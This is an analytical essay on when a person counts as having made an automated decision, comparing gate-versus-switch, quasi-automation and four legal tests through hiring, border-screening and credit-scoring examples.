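Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human involvement by whether the process could produce an outcome without the person. They call the person a gate if nothing happens until they contribute, and a switch if the process runs without them but they can stop it or change the result. On the ten-level list, the boundary falls between level 5, where the computer needs approval, and level 6, where it allows time for a veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between these levels, though they are only one step apart on the list.

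Some decisions take effect by default unless someone objects. For example, the hiring software might prepare 950 rejection emails on Monday and send each one on Friday unless the manager removes that name. The manager is then a switch, who can stop a rejection but doesn't have to act for it to go out. This case is hard to grade because a manager who checks the list carefully and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who never looks at it. Baum and Laux accept that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the outcome, but they still see some value in it, since a vigilant manager would have stopped a bad rejection.

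Suppose the company changes the setting so that the emails go out only after the manager clicks "approve all". The manager is now a gate, but may contribute less than a manager who spent the four days before Friday reading 100 files. Baum and Laux recognise that a gate who rubber-stamps everything provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-prepared switch may protect people better. Their distinction therefore describes where the person stands in the process rather than how much the person contributes.

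Bulk approval can be done with care. Before approving the batch, the manager could read 50 of the 950 rejected applications, chosen at random. If none of the 50 rejections is a mistake, the manager can be 95% confident that no more than about 6% of all the rejections are, though that could still be more than 50 people. The manager has then made a reasonable check of the software without considering most of the applicants, so whether a person was involved depends on whether we mean in the batch or in each rejection.

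The classification also depends on where one process ends and another begins. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car changes lanes only if the driver confirms, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for routes. Similarly, the hiring manager is a gate for the five job offers, but is neither a gate nor a switch for the 950 rejected applicants if the software sends rejections immediately and hides the files.

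Baum and Laux separately ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement without the software. In their example of a hospital warning system, a doctor can override the alerts, but years of working with the system have changed how the doctor recognises danger. Such a doctor may overlook the same patients as the software, and an override is most useful when the person can see what the software missed. A manager who has read only high-scoring applications for years could develop a similar blind spot.

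### Responsibility without control

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for an otherwise automated process that includes a person only as a rubber stamp. In one of his cases, border police use software that estimates from airline records and social media data how likely each passenger is to belong to a certain group of criminals. Officers set the probability above which they search someone. In theory they may ignore a result, but Wagner thinks they are very unlikely to, partly because the police use each search to test and adjust the software.

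The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the field. He also cites an estimate that EU border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, but that figure covers border checks in general, not reviews of the software's results. His figures for self-driving cars are firmer. Experiments suggest that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control, so a driver who has five seconds to prevent a crash is legally responsible for something they can't do.

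Wagner's third case, content moderation at Facebook, combines a rubber stamp with a sift. Moderators had only a few seconds for each item, and software selected which items they saw, based partly on the number and type of complaints.

Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation: the person has little time, lacks qualifications, bears heavy legal liability, gets little support, has to adapt to the system, lacks relevant information, or rarely disagrees with the machine. Time and information are the most useful signs, because an assessor can check them and nobody can review a case properly without both. Rare disagreement is weaker evidence, since a careful reviewer of good software would also seldom disagree. Liability may explain why a company included a person, but it doesn't show that the person lacks control, since surgeons also bear heavy liability and have a great deal of control.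 Wagner sets no threshold for any of the seven, so two assessors could agree on the facts and still classify a process differently.

The officers who choose the probability for searches set a cut-off but never see a file. Baum and Laux call this influence anticipatory if the person who sets the cut-off can look at the results and revise it. If nobody can revise it, they count it as ordinary design. At the hiring company, a head of recruitment who raised the limit from 50 to 100 applicants would put 50 more people in front of the manager without knowing who any of them were.

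This is hard to grade because a rule can leave very different amounts for the software to decide. If the head of recruitment tells the software to reject anyone without a driving licence, a person has decided every rejection and the software only looks up a fact. If the instruction is to reject everyone outside the top 50 scores, the person has decided how many applicants to keep, but the software's scores determine which ones. In both cases a human sets the cut-off and nobody reads the rejected applications.

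### Scores that pass between organisations

One organisation can also produce a score that another uses, as in the SCHUFA case, where the score's legal status depended on how strongly lenders relied on it. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that this is awkward for the agency, which has to give people certain information before it processes their data, when it may not know what its customers will do. Employers and insurers also use credit scores, which makes the scores' effects even harder to predict.

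One solution is to treat every credit agency score as a decision. The article suggests the US Fair Credit Reporting Act as a possible model, because it requires agencies to disclose scores, and the main factors that lowered them, however the scores are used. Treating every score as a decision is an easier rule to apply, but it also covers scores that no lender relies on. The Act arguably supports the simpler conclusion that a legislator can give people a right to see a score and the reasons for it without first settling whether the score is a decision.

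### Four places to draw the line

The simplest test is who has formal authority over the decision, which an outsider can usually establish from documents. By this test, the manager decided all 950 rejections if they could reopen any of them, even if they never did. The test also fits current EU law poorly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that, after SCHUFA, a decision can be automated even if the person responsible has both formal and substantive power to decide.

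A more demanding test is whether a person considered the case. By this test, no person decided the outcome for the 950, whose applications nobody opened, and that is the natural answer. But the test fails when an officer questions a traveller for ten minutes under orders to search everyone the software picks out. The officer has considered the case but has no say in whether to search the traveller.

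Another possible line is whether the outcome would have been different without the tool, which randomised trials of software try to measure. Suppose a checking program finds that an applicant's degree certificate is forged, and the manager confirms this with the university and withdraws the job offer. The applicant would have got the job without the program, but the manager still made the decision, and for a good reason. The test can also fail in the other direction. If the manager would have rejected the same 950 people, the software didn't change the outcome, but it still rejected them.

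The remaining proposal is to ask whether the person could realistically have chosen otherwise, given their time, knowledge and authority. This works well for the officer under orders and the driver who has five seconds. But suppose a manager with a week, the complete files and full authority to reject recommendations accepts 50 of them out of habit without opening any. The manager could easily have chosen otherwise, so the test counts all 50 as human decisions, even though the software determined every one.

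The table shows whether a person decided in each hard case, according to each of the four tests. The answers are based on the assumption that the manager may reopen rejections but has no time to read 950 files, and that officials review red ratings properly.

| Case | Had formal authority | Considered the case | Same outcome without the tool | Could have chosen otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950 applicants rejected in the sift | Yes | No | Depends on what replaces the sift | No |
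| Couple with a red rating | Yes | Yes | Unknown without a comparison | Yes |
| Rejection sent unless someone objects | Yes | Only if someone opened the file | Unknown without a comparison | Only if there was time to read it |
| Loan refused after a bought-in score | Yes, the lender | Only if an officer read the file | Varies between lenders | Depends on the lender's rules |
| 950 rejections approved in one click | Yes | No, except for any sample | Depends on what replaces the software | No, for most of them |
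| Cut-off set in advance | Yes, over the rule | No | Depends on the alternative rule | Yes for the rule, no for one applicant |

Formal authority is the same in every row, so it barely separates these cases. The test of influence can't be applied to any of them until someone has chosen an alternative and made the comparison. The test is therefore valuable to researchers, but it is of almost no use to an applicant who wants to know their rights quickly.

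The other two tests work better together. Requiring both gives a sensible answer for the officer under orders, who considered the traveller but couldn't have chosen otherwise, and for the manager with a free hand who considered nothing. The combined test also comes close to the European criteria for meaningful human involvement. Under this test, applied to one applicant at a time, the software decided the 950 rejections and the manager decided among the 50.

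A difficult case remains when the manager reads only the software's summary of each finalist's application, and one summary leaves out the applicant's best qualification. The manager considered that person and was free to hire them, but relied on a misleading account. It is still worth asking how much the software changed the result, even if the answer doesn't determine who decided.

### Only degrees?

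Looking for a line is arguably a mistake, because time, knowledge and independence are all matters of degree. If 12 seconds is too short to review a file and ten minutes is long enough, no particular second in between turns a rubber stamp into a decision. Ropes & Gray describe the human role as a spectrum with clear cases only at the ends. Baum and Laux's distinction between gates and switches is sharper, but the manager who approves 950 rejections with one click shows that a sharp line can be drawn in an unhelpful place.

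Some lawyers prefer to ask how the software affects people rather than whether it decides. In a series of judgments on airline passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice required someone to re-examine each positive result of a risk assessment individually, by non-automated means, before the authorities took any measure against the passenger. It did not classify the assessments as automated or partly automated. Palmiotto draws a similar lesson from a Canadian case in which two sisters from Somalia lost their refugee status. A tribunal made the decision, but its main evidence was a photo comparison by facial recognition software. If the law treats such an output as evidence, the person affected can demand to see it and challenge it, whether or not the decision was automated.

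This approach protects people whom Article 22 would not cover, but it still needs thresholds. Somebody has to decide what counts as a measure against a passenger and how thorough a re-examination must be.

The main reply to the objection is that a court has to reach a verdict. Even a judge who finds the employer's review 60% meaningful must decide whether a rejected applicant can demand that a person look at the application. Some thresholds are also better than others, even when the boundary is vague. For example, the law could reasonably set adulthood at 17 or 19 instead of 18, but not at five.

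Thresholds have drawbacks. An employer may involve humans only as much as it must to stay outside the rules, and *Unequal Uncertainty* notes that critics of Britain's 2025 law expect it to encourage this kind of token involvement. The paper also points out that the law lets a minister define when human involvement is meaningful. A new definition could therefore raise or lower the official number of automated decisions even if no workplace changed what it does.

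Counting automated decisions also requires a threshold, as well as a unit such as employers or applicants. Suppose a regulator surveys 100 employers with 1,000 applicants each. Sixty use the software sift, and forty have people read every application. If the regulator classifies each employer by its final step, none of the hiring is automated. If it counts employers that reject anyone automatically, the figure is 60%. If it counts applicants whom software rejected without a person reading their application, the figure is 57%. A later survey could report a large increase in automation just by switching from the first definition to either of the others.
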